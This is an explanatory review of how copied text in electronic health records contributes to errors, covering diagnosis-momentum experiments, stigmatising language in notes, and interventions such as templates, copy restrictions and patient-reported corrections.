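In more recent research, it is also hard to separate the effects of copying from those of illness. Grattan and colleagues cite studies in which heavy duplication was associated with readmissions and hospital-acquired infections. But the sickest patients tend to stay longest, so their clinicians have more notes to copy, and these patients would be more likely to get an infection or be readmitted anyway.

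### Copied advice and blood sugar

The diabetes study has a similar problem, and its result may not be about harm. Turchin and colleagues (2011) examined doctors' notes that recorded advice to patients with diabetes about diet, exercise or weight. They counted advice as copied if the sentence was identical to one in the same doctor's previous note on that patient. They looked at how soon patients reached their target for HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months.

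Tsou and colleagues reported that each additional newly worded record of counselling per month was associated with more than four times the rate of reaching the blood sugar target among patients who had not yet reached it (hazard ratio 4.35). Neither copied advice nor notes without advice were associated with better blood sugar.

A copied sentence is unlikely to raise a patient's blood sugar by itself. More likely, some doctors copied the sentence forward without repeating the advice, so the note recorded counselling that never took place. If so, the study is evidence of errors of commission in copied text. Any harm to patients would come from the missing counselling, which would have been missing even if the note had been accurate.

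Billing data from the same group support this reading. In *Following the money*, Zhang, Shubina and colleagues (2013) studied 155,168 visits by 16,164 patients with diabetes in Boston. Of the visits with a record of lifestyle advice, 12.3% had copied text. Doctors could charge more for a visit if they documented enough counselling time. Yet when the note recorded this time, the odds of a higher charge were 70.5% lower with copied advice than with newly written advice. The researchers suggest that doctors had copied both the advice and the time from an old note but billed for the care they had actually given, which would make the bill more accurate than the note. However, only about 2% of the visits had a record of counselling time, so the finding rests on a small part of the data.

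Differences between the patients could also explain part of the original result. In the later data, patients with copied notes had more other illnesses and had spent an average of 50 months with raised blood sugar, compared with 31 months for the rest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may copy more for complex patients, whose history they have to document repeatedly. Persistently high blood sugar could itself lead to more copying, because patients who have it keep returning for advice, and each visit adds a note that the doctor can copy from later.

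### Cases of severe injury

The strongest evidence that copied text can contribute to an injury comes from individual cases. PSNet's *“Copy and Paste” Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* describes one of the most serious. A 38-year-old man arrived at hospital confused after a motorcycle crash. On day 6, an MRI showed a small amount of blood or fluid around the spinal cord in his neck, with no pressure on the cord. None of the progress notes mentioned this finding.

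From day 5 to day 10, the surgical team's notes contained identical physical examinations, each filled in automatically from an earlier note and each including the phrase "moves all extremities". But nurses recorded that the man still pulled his legs away from stimulation on day 7 and no longer did on day 8. On day 9 a nurse wrote that he could not move either leg and added "team aware". The team did not obtain another MRI until day 13. It showed a large collection of blood pressing on the spinal cord. Surgeons operated urgently, but six months later the man still had almost complete paralysis below the base of the neck.

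The case doesn't establish that copying paralysed him, because other failures may have contributed. Scott MacDonald, a physician who wrote the accompanying commentary, points to several. The surgeons may have overlooked the radiologist's finding. The nurse may not have told them about the paralysis, or may have told a different team. Doctors often don't read nurses' notes, partly because the software makes them hard to find. MacDonald cites a study in which attending physicians and residents viewed fewer than 20% of nurses' notes.

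The copied examination may have contributed to the delay, because a consultant or a doctor on the next shift who read "moves all extremities" would have had less reason to check the man's legs. Or the real failure may have been that nobody on the team examined him properly, and the copied text was only a sign of it. In that case, a ban on copying might have left that part of the note blank without preventing the delay. The published account doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may be.

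Tsou and colleagues summarise three other cases of serious harm, in which the role of copying is somewhat clearer:

- A cancer patient with a history of pulmonary embolism was supposed to receive heparin to prevent blood clots. The admission note recorded this plan, but nobody ordered the drug. After the patient moved to another service, clinicians copied the statement for five days, presumably assuming that the treatment was under way. Shortly after going home, the patient had another embolism.
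- A man with a newly discovered heart rhythm problem left an emergency department with instructions to have a stress test. His primary care physician failed to diagnose his heart disease and copied the same assessment and plan through 12 visits over two years. The man died of a heart attack, and the physician was found liable.
- A doctor recorded that an infant with a fever had no exposure to tuberculosis, although the child had recently been in a country where the disease was common. Copying carried the false history through two weeks of visits. The infant turned out to have tuberculous meningitis and was left with lasting damage.

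In all three cases, someone made a mistake before any text was copied. Copying then removed later chances for a clinician to notice the mistake by checking the medication record or asking about travel again. The "PE" case is similar, although there the copied history led to an unnecessary CT scan rather than an injury.

Many copied errors never harm a patient. PSNet also describes a man whose problem list included a caesarean section and a hysterectomy. His wife often came to the clinic with him, and someone had copied her history into his record, where it stayed for several years. A doctor noticed it when the man asked for his records before moving. An error this absurd is easy to spot, whereas a false negative answer about tuberculosis looks like any other line in a note. Counting errors therefore gives little idea of how many patients they injure.

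Legal claims and incident reports give only a rough indication of how often copied text harms patients. *Strategies for Patient Safety*, a newsletter from the malpractice insurer CRICO, analysed US malpractice cases that closed between 2017 and 2021. Problems with electronic records contributed to about 1% of them, and roughly a third of those, or about 0.3% of all cases, involved copied or pre-filled text. These cases were more likely than others to end in a payment, although the average payment, around $450,000, was not significantly different. Tsou and colleagues examined 12 copying incidents that healthcare providers reported to a safety organisation between 2013 and 2015. None had caused serious harm, but they included test results in the wrong patients' charts and two tissue samples with the same label.

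Both sources probably miss many cases. Most injured patients never sue, and a hospital can report a copying incident only if someone realises that copying was involved. In the motorcyclist's case, the evidence was visible because the nurses had written their own observations. If they had copied theirs as well, the record would have shown him as able to move his legs until the day of the second scan.

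## Does a diagnosis in the notes sway the next clinician?

A false diagnosis in a record can harm a patient only if a later clinician relies on it. Experiments show that clinicians often rely on earlier diagnoses, but the size of the effect varies widely. In one simulation, a wrong diagnosis from a family doctor cut the share of medical students who recognised a heart attack from 92% to 27%. In another experiment, wrong diagnoses in referral letters had no measurable effect on accuracy.

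### Diagnosis momentum and its neighbours

Diagnosis momentum is the tendency of a diagnosis to gain acceptance as it passes from one clinician to the next without new evidence. The term goes back at least to Croskerry's *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making* (2002), a catalogue of thirty biases and failed mental shortcuts in emergency medicine, where he wrote that diagnoses can "gather momentum without gathering verification". In his account, the process typically starts with an opinion about the cause of the symptoms, possibly from someone with no medical training. For example, a relative might suggest a cause to the patient, who repeats it to a paramedic, who tells a nurse. By the time a physician hears it, it may seem almost certain.

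Three other terms describe similar mistakes. Suppose a patient with chest pain has an old blood clot in the lung listed in his record. Anchoring is when a physician immediately fixes on a new clot and then gives too little weight to later evidence against it. Framing is the influence of how someone presents the problem, such as when a nurse writes "possible clot" instead of "chest pain". Premature closure is accepting a diagnosis before verifying it properly.

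A physician can anchor or close a case too early without having read anyone else's notes. Croskerry distinguishes diagnosis momentum from premature closure by the fact that momentum usually involves several people. *Selected Biases*, a University of Pittsburgh teaching handout, instead lists framing, anchoring and diagnostic momentum as types of premature closure. In practice they probably work together. One clinician anchors on an inherited diagnosis and passes it on, and the next clinician sees a diagnosis that two people appear to support.

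A recorded diagnosis is likely to sway the next clinician when a patient moves from an emergency department to a hospital ward. Kshatri (2026), in *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, points out that emergency physicians often have to start treatment before all the results are back, so many of their diagnoses are provisional. That does no harm if the ward team knows it, but a team that doesn't may treat a hypothesis as a fact. In Kshatri's invented examples, the label "gastritis" hides a heart attack, and "known seizure disorder" hides low blood sugar.

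### The wrong diagnosis in the simulator

In a randomised trial, *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) asked 156 fourth-year medical students in Basel to assess a mannequin that breathed and had a pulse. It simulated a 49-year-old man having a heart attack, with chest pain and shortness of breath, and a physician in another room answered the students' questions as the patient.

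Each student worked alone, playing the doctor on call. When the student asked why he had come, the patient said his family doctor had sent him to hospital urgently. In one version the family doctor had called it only a medical emergency, in another a heart attack, and in the third a pulmonary embolism. The rest of the script was identical. Students who heard about an embolism had five minutes instead of four, to give them time to check that diagnosis.

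With no earlier diagnosis, 48 of 52 students (92%) recognised the heart attack. Of the students given the correct diagnosis, 49 of 52 (94%) recognised it, but only 14 of 52 (27%) did when given the wrong one. Most of the others given the wrong diagnosis, 31 students, settled on an embolism. In that group of 52, 22 students requested a D-dimer test, which helps to detect clots, and only one gave aspirin, a standard treatment for a heart attack. In the group given no diagnosis, nobody requested the clot test and nine gave aspirin.

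The students could have found the evidence against an embolism by questioning the patient. He would have described a pressing pain that spread to his left elbow and neck and did not change with his breathing, and he had no swollen leg, recent operation or previous clot. But the students typically asked only one question specific to an embolism. Those who asked what the pain felt like and where it spread were more likely to get the diagnosis right. Students who knew that a pressing pain that spreads is typical of a heart attack were no more likely to ask about it.

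Students given the correct diagnosis were also less thorough, asking a median of five questions compared with seven in the group given no diagnosis. So both groups given a diagnosis did little to test it, and one group was lucky that its diagnosis was correct.

Experience seemed to help, but not completely. Meyer and colleagues repeated the trial with 44 physicians, most of whom had graduated several years earlier. Of those given no diagnosis, 20 of 21 (95%) recognised the heart attack, compared with 15 of 23 (65%) given the wrong one. Six of those 23 (26%, misprinted as 19% in the paper's abstract) chose an embolism.

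The physicians' mistakes might have had less serious consequences than the students'. Of the 23 physicians with the wrong diagnosis, 21 either recognised the heart attack or ordered a full electrocardiogram, which would most likely have prevented harm. Only 54% of the students did so. The researchers stopped the physicians' part early, with about half the planned participants, because the difference was already large. Trials that stop for this reason tend to overestimate the effect.

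### Written cases and recorded handoffs

The effect also appears when doctors read about a patient. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012) gave 38 residents in the Netherlands eight written cases from real patients, each with a suggested diagnosis at the top. Half of the suggestions were wrong. The residents had 75 seconds per case to agree or disagree with the suggestion.

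The residents accepted 80% of the correct suggestions. The paper's discussion says they also accepted 52% of the wrong ones, but this doesn't match its own results. On average, the residents rejected about 2.35 of the four wrong suggestions, or 59%, so they accepted 41%. Even 41% is high for a task in which they only had to disagree with a wrong suggestion.

Harder cases don't seem to explain this. In a pilot, 15 similar participants diagnosed the same cases without any suggestion. They were right 82% of the time on the cases that later carried a wrong suggestion and 70% of the time on the others, so the cases with wrong suggestions were, if anything, easier.

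The researchers expected residents to become more trusting after four correct suggestions in a row and more sceptical after four wrong ones, but the order made no difference. Four cases may be too few to change how much someone trusts a source, especially if nobody tells them which suggestions were wrong. A clinician who copies from a colleague's notes may be in a similar position, since many errors are never discovered.

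In a Japanese trial published in 2024, 40 interns each listened to eight recorded handoffs, the briefings that one clinician gives another when passing on a patient. Four of the handoffs included a correct working diagnosis and four included a wrong one. The interns' answers were wrong 20.6% of the time after a correct diagnosis (33 of 160) and 57.5% after a wrong one (92 of 160). The researchers attributed 48 of those 92 errors to diagnosis momentum. Without those 48, the error rate after a wrong diagnosis would have been 27.5%, fairly close to the rate after a correct one.

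This trial also tested whether it helps to hear the diagnosis last. Half of the interns heard it at the start of each handoff and half at the end, but the error rates were almost identical, at 39.4% and 38.8%. If the interns had mainly anchored on whatever they heard first, we would expect fewer errors when the diagnosis came last. They may instead have trusted the diagnosis because a colleague had made it. However, the trial was small and could have missed a difference of about ten percentage points in either direction.

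The exception is Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*. In their main analysis, 39 medical interns in the Netherlands each diagnosed six fictional patients from referral letters. Two letters gave only the main complaint, two added a correct diagnosis and two added a wrong one. The interns' accuracy, confidence and time taken hardly differed between the three types of letter. But they listed fewer possible diagnoses when the letter suggested one, averaging 1.52 with a correct suggestion and 1.42 with a wrong one, compared with 1.85 without any.

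The table shows how often participants were right in each experiment. In the work by van den Berge and colleagues, participants were right if they accepted a correct suggestion or rejected a wrong one.

| Experiment | No earlier diagnosis | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues, students | 92% | 94% | 27% |
| Meyer and colleagues, physicians | 95% | Not tested | 65% |
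| van den Berge and colleagues, residents | 70% and 82% (separate pilot) | 80% | 59% |
| Japanese handoff trial, interns | Not tested | 79.4% | 42.5% |
| Staal and colleagues, interns | 46% | 57% | 51% |

### Why the results differ

Staal and colleagues suggest that their interns resisted the wrong diagnoses because they were inexperienced. Experienced doctors often recognise a disease from its pattern, while beginners have to work through the facts and so might notice a contradiction. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the Basel trial, where the students were also inexperienced and did much worse than the physicians.

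The way participants got their information may be a better explanation. A referral letter gives the reader the relevant facts, whatever diagnosis it suggests. In the simulator, the students had to decide what to ask, and the wrong diagnosis could keep them from asking the questions that would have exposed it. Most real consultations resemble the simulator in this respect, although clinicians usually have more than five minutes and can order tests. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Dutch residents also had the facts in writing and still accepted many wrong suggestions. But they were short of time, and agreeing takes less effort than finding another diagnosis.

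The difficulty of the cases matters too. Staal's interns were right less than half the time without any suggestion, so a wrong suggestion had fewer correct answers to change. In one case the patient had ovarian torsion, in which the ovary twists and cuts off its own blood supply. Only 2 of 12 interns recognised it without a suggestion, and 2 of 15 did when the letter suggested appendicitis. When the letter suggested the correct diagnosis, 6 of 12 did.

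The study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Each intern saw only two letters of each kind, and some single-case results look like noise. For example, all 12 interns who received no suggestion recognised heart failure, compared with only 11 of the 16 whose letter named it.

It is not clear how much the shorter lists matter. A physician who has already considered an alternative may find it easier to return to when the patient's condition changes, so a shorter list could cause trouble later. But the interns may only have dropped some unlikely options. They wrote the lists after diagnosing all six patients, so the lists may not reflect what they considered while making each diagnosis.

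Each of these experiments tested one step, from an earlier diagnosis to a single reader or listener, and none followed a diagnosis through several clinicians. The results make diagnosis momentum plausible, because the same effect could occur at every handoff, but they don't show that a diagnosis becomes more convincing each time someone passes it on.

### Heart failure as the reason for the visit

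Evidence also comes from real emergency departments, but it is harder to interpret. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, analysed 108,019 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2011 and 2018 by patients with heart failure who came in with shortness of breath. Both heart failure and a pulmonary embolism can cause this symptom. A nurse recorded the reason for each visit before the physician saw the patient, and 4.1% of these entries mentioned heart failure, for example as "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure).

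The researchers compared visits to the same physician and adjusted for patient differences such as earlier clots, recent surgery and a fast heart rate. When the entry mentioned heart failure, physicians tested 8.8% of patients for an embolism, compared with 13.4% when it didn't, and took 15.5 minutes longer when they did test. They also ordered a blood test for heart failure more often (78.0% against 71.1%).

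Within 30 days, physicians had diagnosed an embolism in about the same share of both groups, 1.2% with the mention and 1.1% without, so a difference in risk does not seem to justify the reduced testing. In the emergency department itself, they diagnosed an embolism in 0.08% of patients with the mention and 0.23% of the others. Ly and colleagues conclude that the mention probably delayed some diagnoses.

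The evidence for a delay is weaker than the size of the database suggests. Heart failure appeared in the entries for only about 4,400 visits. Before adjustment, physicians diagnosed an embolism in the emergency department in 0.05% of those visits, or about two patients. At the rate for the other visits, they would have diagnosed about eleven. The 30-day comparison is also imprecise, since it is compatible with anything from a roughly one-fifth lower risk to a one-third higher risk in the group whose entries mentioned heart failure.

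The patients themselves, rather than the nurse's entry, may have swayed the physicians. Patients who blamed their heart failure for their symptoms probably told both the nurse and the physician, and the researchers could not separate the two influences. They also did not know whether any delay harmed a patient, and they expect anchoring to explain only a small part of delayed diagnoses. Even when the nurse's entry did not mention heart failure, emergency physicians caught only about a fifth of the embolisms diagnosed within 30 days, although some of the rest may have formed after the visit.

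The entries were also true, because every patient had heart failure. The study therefore shows how a correct statement in a prominent place might narrow a physician's attention. It does not test the effect of a false statement, as in the "PE" case, where the record led a physician to look for a clot rather than overlook one.

### When an earlier diagnosis helps

Clinicians can't ignore earlier diagnoses, because most of them are probably right. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, a study of 515 patients at a Swiss hospital, found that the emergency and discharge diagnoses differed in 10.1% of cases. The other 90% weren't necessarily correct, because the ward doctors had presumably seen the emergency diagnosis and may have repeated some of its mistakes.

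An earlier clinician may also have seen something that is no longer visible. In one of Kshatri's examples, a patient with a severe infection arrives with dangerously low blood pressure, receives fluids, and reaches the ward with normal blood pressure. A ward doctor who disregarded the earlier assessment could easily underestimate how ill the patient was.

Whether an earlier diagnosis helps on balance depends partly on how well the next clinician would do without it. Suppose that nine out of ten inherited diagnoses are right. With the success rates of Meyer's students, the overall accuracy would be:

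0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 27% ≈ 87%

This is worse than the 92% they achieved with no diagnosis. Because they already did so well on this patient, a wrong diagnosis could lower their score far more than a correct one could raise it.

The residents who read written cases had more to gain. With their results, the same mix of suggestions gives:

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 59% ≈ 78%

Based on the pilot results for the same mix of cases, the figure without suggestions is about 71%. The comparison is rough and somewhat favours the suggestions, because pilot participants had to name the disease while the residents only had to agree or disagree. Still, it suggests that an inherited diagnosis helps most when the next clinician would struggle alone, and is riskiest when a few ordinary questions would have given the answer.

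### Counting one note three times

Copying can also make one opinion look like several, as in the "PE" case. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter.

Suppose that 5% of patients like this one have a certain condition, so the odds are 1 to 19. A physician examines the patient and writes a note in favour of the diagnosis. Physicians write such a note four times as often about patients who have the condition as about patients who don't, so the note multiplies the odds by 4:

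1/19 × 4 = 4/19, a probability of 4/(4 + 19) ≈ 17%

The condition is now more likely than before, but the patient probably still doesn't have it. Then two colleagues copy the note without examining the patient. A reader who takes the three notes for three independent opinions multiplies by 4 each time:

1/19 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/19, a probability of 64/(64 + 19) ≈ 77%

The diagnosis has gone from unlikely to likely with no new evidence, so the correct probability is still 17%. If the colleagues copy every note, they are as likely to copy a wrong diagnosis as a right one, so the correct multiplier for a copy is 1.

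Real copies can be slightly stronger evidence than that, because some clinicians correct what they copy. Suppose each colleague always keeps a true diagnosis but deletes a false one 20% of the time. Each surviving copy then multiplies the odds that the diagnosis is true by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the original and two copies together give a probability of about 25%. That is more than 17% but far below 77%, which would be right if all three physicians had examined the patient independently.

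A diagnosis can also lead to other entries in the record that seem to confirm it. If someone in the "PE" case had prescribed a blood thinner because of the false history, the next reader could have taken the prescription as confirmation. Repetition can also make a condition look less likely, as the motorcyclist's copied examinations may have done.

The calculation shows what would happen if clinicians counted copies as separate evidence, but not whether they do. Croskerry thought that emergency physicians mostly don't calculate probabilities formally, and the experiments described here gave each participant only one earlier diagnosis per patient. A direct test would give some readers one note and others the same note with several copies, then compare their confidence.

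### Attitudes pass through notes too

A note can also pass on its writer's opinion of the patient. In a randomised experiment published in 2018, 413 medical students and residents at a US teaching hospital each read one of two notes about the same fictional patient. He was a 28-year-old man who had come to the emergency department with an attack of severe pain caused by sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder.

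The medical facts were the same in both notes, but one used stigmatising language that the researchers had taken from real records. It described the patient as insisting that his pain was "still a 10" and refusing his oxygen mask. The neutral note gave his pain as 10 out of 10 and described him as not tolerating the mask. The stigmatising note also mentioned that he had been hanging out with friends outside a McDonald's, which had no bearing on his treatment.

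Readers of the stigmatising note had a more negative attitude towards him, averaging 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, compared with 25.1 for readers of the neutral note. Residents who had read the stigmatising note also chose less aggressive pain treatment for him (4.7 against 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7).

More than half of the readers given the stigmatising note thought its author had a negative attitude towards the patient and, when asked, could point to the phrases that suggested it. So noticing the bias did not reliably protect them from it, although the researchers asked about the author's attitude only after the readers had reported their own.

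The two notes differed in about twenty places, so a typical note probably has a smaller effect. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found stigmatising language about diabetes, substance use or chronic pain in 1 in 40 hospital admission notes. It was more common in notes about Black patients than in those about white patients.

Spoken handoffs can have a similar effect. In *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, Wesevich, Langan and colleagues (2024) played 169 residents and medical students either a biased or a neutral recorded handoff for each patient. The biased versions again led to less positive attitudes toward the patients. Participants also remembered less when the speaker blamed the patient or a parent, with 77% correctly answering a question about the patient's care, compared with 93% after the neutral versions.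 Across all types of bias, the difference in recall was small and could have been due to chance.

The blame may not explain all of the lost recall, because at least one of the biased instructions was also less clear. In one handoff about a woman with diabetes, participants had to remember that she could eat once her blood sugar fell below a certain level. The neutral speaker told them to order her a diet, while the biased one told them to let her eat "if she's bugging you".

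An attitude recorded in the notes, such as that a patient is "difficult", is harder to correct than a diagnosis because no test can disprove it the way a scan can rule out a clot. A clinician who reads the note may also treat the patient less patiently, and the patient's reaction could then seem to confirm it.

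## What has reduced errors in medical records?

Hospitals have shortened their notes and reduced copying, but few studies have checked whether this made the notes more accurate. The evidence is better for methods that get new information from the patient. Patients who read their own notes report mistakes, and clinicians correct some of them. Tests can also show that a recorded penicillin allergy is false, although some false allergies reappear in the record after clinicians remove them.

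### Marking copied text

In February 2016 the Partnership for Health IT Patient Safety, a US group of clinicians, software companies and safety experts, published four recommendations on copying. A systematic review by Tsou and colleagues supported them. The Partnership recommended that EHR software make copied text easy to recognise, and that readers be able to find its provenance, meaning who wrote it, when and in what context. It also recommended that hospitals train staff to copy safely and regularly monitor how they do it.

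The first two would have helped in the "PE" case. A mark on the letters would have shown the emergency physician that nobody had typed them for this visit. A link to their source could have led him to the old entry where they meant "physical examination".

Marking copied text has drawbacks, though. Several organisations told the Partnership that their systems slowed down significantly after they introduced it, and users may switch it off for that reason. Extra fonts and colours can also make a note harder to read. If clinicians copied half of a note, highlighting that half does little to show the reader which statements to check.

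Members of the Partnership thought that training would be easy to introduce, since few organisations had any rules on copying. A US government report had found that only 24% had a copy-paste policy. Monitoring would be harder, because most software could not yet support it. Monitoring might work well where a few people do most of the copying. In an older study of Veterans Affairs records, 4.2% of authors were responsible for more than 80% of the copied examinations. But feedback to the few people who copy most would achieve less in a unit like the one in Portland, where every resident's note in the sample contained copied text.

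The Partnership ranked its proposals by feasibility, importance and likely impact. It did not test whether any of them reduced errors.

### Tracking the source of every character

Epic's software already collects much of the data needed to mark and monitor copied text. It labels every character in a note with one of 12 sources, and a reviewer can highlight the copied characters, as Grattan and colleagues did to count errors.

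The labels don't always identify the original author. If a second doctor copies a sentence from the first doctor's note, and a third copies it from the second's, the software may credit the second doctor. In the "PE" case, a label might have pointed to the last person who carried the history forward, and the emergency physician would then have had to search back through the notes one by one.

A correct label also can't show whether a statement is true, so someone still has to compare the statement with the orders and test results. Grattan and colleagues know of no automated way to do this. They considered 180 notes the most one reviewer could manage, which was about 3% of the notes the unit's residents wrote in 2022.

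So far, researchers have mostly used the labels to measure how much text clinicians copy. Grattan and colleagues say that hospitals' own quality reviews often check only that the documentation needed for billing exists. They suggest showing clinicians how much they copy, and checking for copied text whenever a hospital investigates a serious incident. These checks could also produce better evidence on harm from copying.

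### Templates and teaching

Hospitals can also shorten notes by redesigning the template so that the software inserts less. Kahn, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *A Prescription for Note Bloat*, tested this at four US teaching hospitals. Their template gave the prompt "I have reviewed all the labs from today. Pertinent labs include…" and left the intern, a first-year trainee doctor, to type the rest, rather than importing every laboratory result. It also had a free-text field for the physical examination and a checklist of easily forgotten items, such as discharge plans. The interns heard a lecture on good notes and could choose whether to use the template.

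Kahn and colleagues compared 200 notes from before the change with 199 from after it. The average length fell by about a quarter, from 361 lines to 265, and interns signed their notes about 1.3 hours earlier in the day. The share of notes with only the relevant results, and no old ones, rose from 29% to 63%. Kahn and colleagues suggest that automatic text may slow interns down because it produces bloated notes that are hard to work with the next day. However, the researchers recorded when interns signed their notes, not how long they spent writing them.

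Experience may explain part of the improvement. The earlier notes were written from September to December and the later ones from April to June of the same academic year, when the interns had several more months of practice. Even the later notes written without the template averaged 326 lines, somewhat fewer than before. Those written with it averaged 239 lines, but the interns who chose to use it may already have been more careful writers. Results varied between hospitals. In San Diego, only 21% of the later notes used the template, and notes did not get shorter. In Iowa, 79% of the later notes used it, but the quality ratings did not improve significantly.

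The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on length. Graders rated how free each note was of incorrect information, and the average rose from 3.8 to 4.1 out of 5. But the graders were teaching doctors involved in the study, and they knew which notes were written after the change. They could consult the patient's record, but they gave an overall impression rather than counting errors. They also agreed poorly with each other. The intraclass correlation for the total quality score was 0.14, which means that only roughly 14% of the variation in individual graders' scores reflected differences between the notes.

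*The Effectiveness of a Bundled Intervention to Improve Resident Progress Notes* (Dean, Eickhoff and Bakel, 2015) describes a University of Wisconsin project that combined guidelines, a template and teaching for new paediatric interns. Graders scored 25 notes from before the change and 25 from the next year's interns. Notes with an uncluttered list of vital signs rose from 1 in 25 to 21 in 25. The graders agreed almost perfectly in the first round, with an intraclass correlation of 0.96, but the questions were mainly about visible features such as clutter and copied sections.

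Copying did not decrease. The number of notes with an entirely new assessment fell from 12 to 7, and the number with a newly written physical examination fell from 20 to 17. Both changes could be due to chance, and Dean and colleagues noticed that a few of the later interns were especially prone to copying. A template can remove a table of old results from the note, but it does not stop an intern from pasting in yesterday's assessment.

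A more recent redesign at a New York teaching hospital had small effects. In *Less Is More*, Fish and Nguyen compared 894 notes from the summer of 2024 with 1,449 from the summer of 2025, after the hospital introduced a new template and a teaching session for interns.

| Project | Length | Copying | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four US hospitals, 2014 | 361 to 265 lines | Notes copied from another physician: 14% to 5%, possibly by chance | Graders' rating: 3.8 to 4.1 out of 5 |
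| Wisconsin, 2011 | Not reported | Notes with an entirely new assessment: 48% to 28%, possibly by chance | Not measured |
| New York, 2025 | 6,718 to 6,515 characters | Copied-forward share: 49% to 45% | Not reported |

Repeated feedback may work better than a single lecture. *Standardized Neonatal ICU Progress Note Template and Feedback System* describes a newborn unit that combined a template with several rounds of auditing and feedback. Compliance with seven key documentation points rose from 35% to 81%. The paper concludes that standard templates reduce inaccurate documentation, but compliance only partly measures accuracy, since a required item can be present but wrong.

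### Refusing to save similar notes

Tri-Service General Hospital in Taipei took a stricter approach in July 2016, when its software began blocking staff from saving progress notes that were more than 70% similar to earlier ones. *Restricted use of copy and paste in electronic health records* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared the six months before this policy with the two and a half years after it.

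The average prevalence of copied text fell from 35.7% to 23.7%. The share of patients who returned to hospital with the same disease within 14 days also fell, from 3.46% to 1.5%. Length of stay and deaths in hospital hardly changed. The share of discharge summaries that doctors completed within three days fell from 93.7% to 90.6% in the first 11 months, then largely recovered.

The fall in readmissions is large, but there are several reasons to doubt that the policy caused it. The study had no comparison hospital, and its six-month baseline was short. Copying was already falling by about 2.1% a month before July 2016, while the hospital was educating staff about the coming policy. In the first 11 months of the restriction, it fell at almost the same rate, about 2.3% a month.

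The timing of the readmissions doesn't fit well either:

| Period | Average copying | Trend in copying | Average readmission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2016 (before the policy) | 35.7% | Falling | 3.46% |
| July 2016 to May 2017 | 26.6% | Falling | 2.68% |
| June to September 2017 | 22.8% | Rising | 0.86% |
| Late 2017 to December 2018 | 21.8% | Fluctuating | 0.81% |

The timing suggests that the fall in copying did not cause the fall in readmissions. Copying fell by 9 percentage points between the first and second periods and by only 4 between the second and third, but most of the fall in readmissions came between the second and third. Copying was also rising from month to month during the third period.

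Other changes at the hospital could have affected the figures. The hospital introduced electronic medication notes for inpatients in 2017, around when readmissions fell most. Readmissions counted in the study only if the diagnosis was the same as before, so a change in how doctors recorded diagnoses could have lowered the rate even if just as many patients returned.

Cheng and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation of 0.62 between copying in one month and readmissions in the next, but two figures that both decline over three years tend to correlate even if they are unrelated. The paper's title says only that the restriction "potentially" improves care. Grattan and colleagues overstate the result when they cite the paper as evidence that banning copy-paste "has been shown to reduce hospital readmissions". The hospital had restricted copying but had not banned it.

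The researchers did not check the notes for errors. A limit on similarity could lead doctors to reword a false statement rather than correct it, because rewording can bring a note below 70%. The software might also reject an accurate note about a patient whose condition has barely changed. Steinkamp and colleagues warned that a full ban could scatter information across more notes, and a strict limit could have the same effect.

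### Patients who read their notes

Patients and their families know some things that no order or scan can confirm. Tsou and colleagues mention a comatose patient whose notes had read "postoperative day 2" every day for five and a half weeks. A physician told the family that the patient had just had surgery. The family knew this was wrong, and the physician never regained their trust.

Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, surveyed patients at three US health systems that let them read their notes online. Of 22,889 people who had read at least one note in the past year, 4,830 (21%) said they had found a mistake at some point, and 42% of those who had found one considered their most serious mistake at least somewhat serious.

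The researchers classified 356 descriptions of mistakes that patients considered very serious. The most common concerned a diagnosis (98), the medical history (85), and medications or allergies (50). In 23 cases the note seemed to be about someone else. One person's record listed lung cancer, but they had only ever had a collapsed lung. Another patient wrote that she had been advised to have an abortion because the note said the sac in her womb had reached 25 millimetres with no sign of an embryo. She compared the note with the ultrasound report, which gave 2.5 millimetres.

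Nobody checked these reports against the records, so the 21% is the share of readers who thought they had found a mistake. Only 22% of invited patients answered the survey, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to respond. The survey may also have missed some mistakes, because patients can't notice a mistake about something they were never told. The figure covers all the notes each person had read, so it can't be compared with an error rate per note.

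Still, patients can check parts of the record that other audits miss, such as symptoms and physical examinations. In the survey by Bell and colleagues, 24 of the very serious reports concerned the physical examination, including documented parts that patients said the clinician never performed.

A patient's report of an error helps only if someone acts on it. An earlier pilot at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave patients and families an online form for reporting problems in their notes. According to Health Data Management's *OpenNotes online reporting tool enhances patient engagement, safety*, clinicians judged 64% of the reported concerns to be definite or possible safety concerns. Of the cases that staff confirmed with patients, 57% led to a change in the record or the patient's care. This is more direct evidence of correction than any of the template studies provide.

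Patients and families do not tell the clinic about many of the mistakes they notice in medical records. In a survey summarised by AHRQ PSNet, only about half of those who noticed a serious mistake reported it. Some had no clear way to do so, and others did not feel supported. *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records*, a survey in four northern European countries, found that half of those who noticed errors took action.

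Sweden's experience suggests that a comment box alone is not enough. In *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*, Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund (2026) analysed 1,655 comments that patients in the Uppsala region attached to their notes between 2015 and 2021. About 36% concerned errors, missing information or disagreements, such as "It's the left foot, not the right". But most weren't about the content of the notes; some asked for prescriptions, and a few mentioned suicidal thoughts.

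Clinicians saw only a small symbol next to the note and were not legally required to read the comment. Hagström and colleagues could not see the notes, so they do not know how many of the complaints were right or led to a correction. The function stopped being available at the end of 2021, when its software became obsolete.

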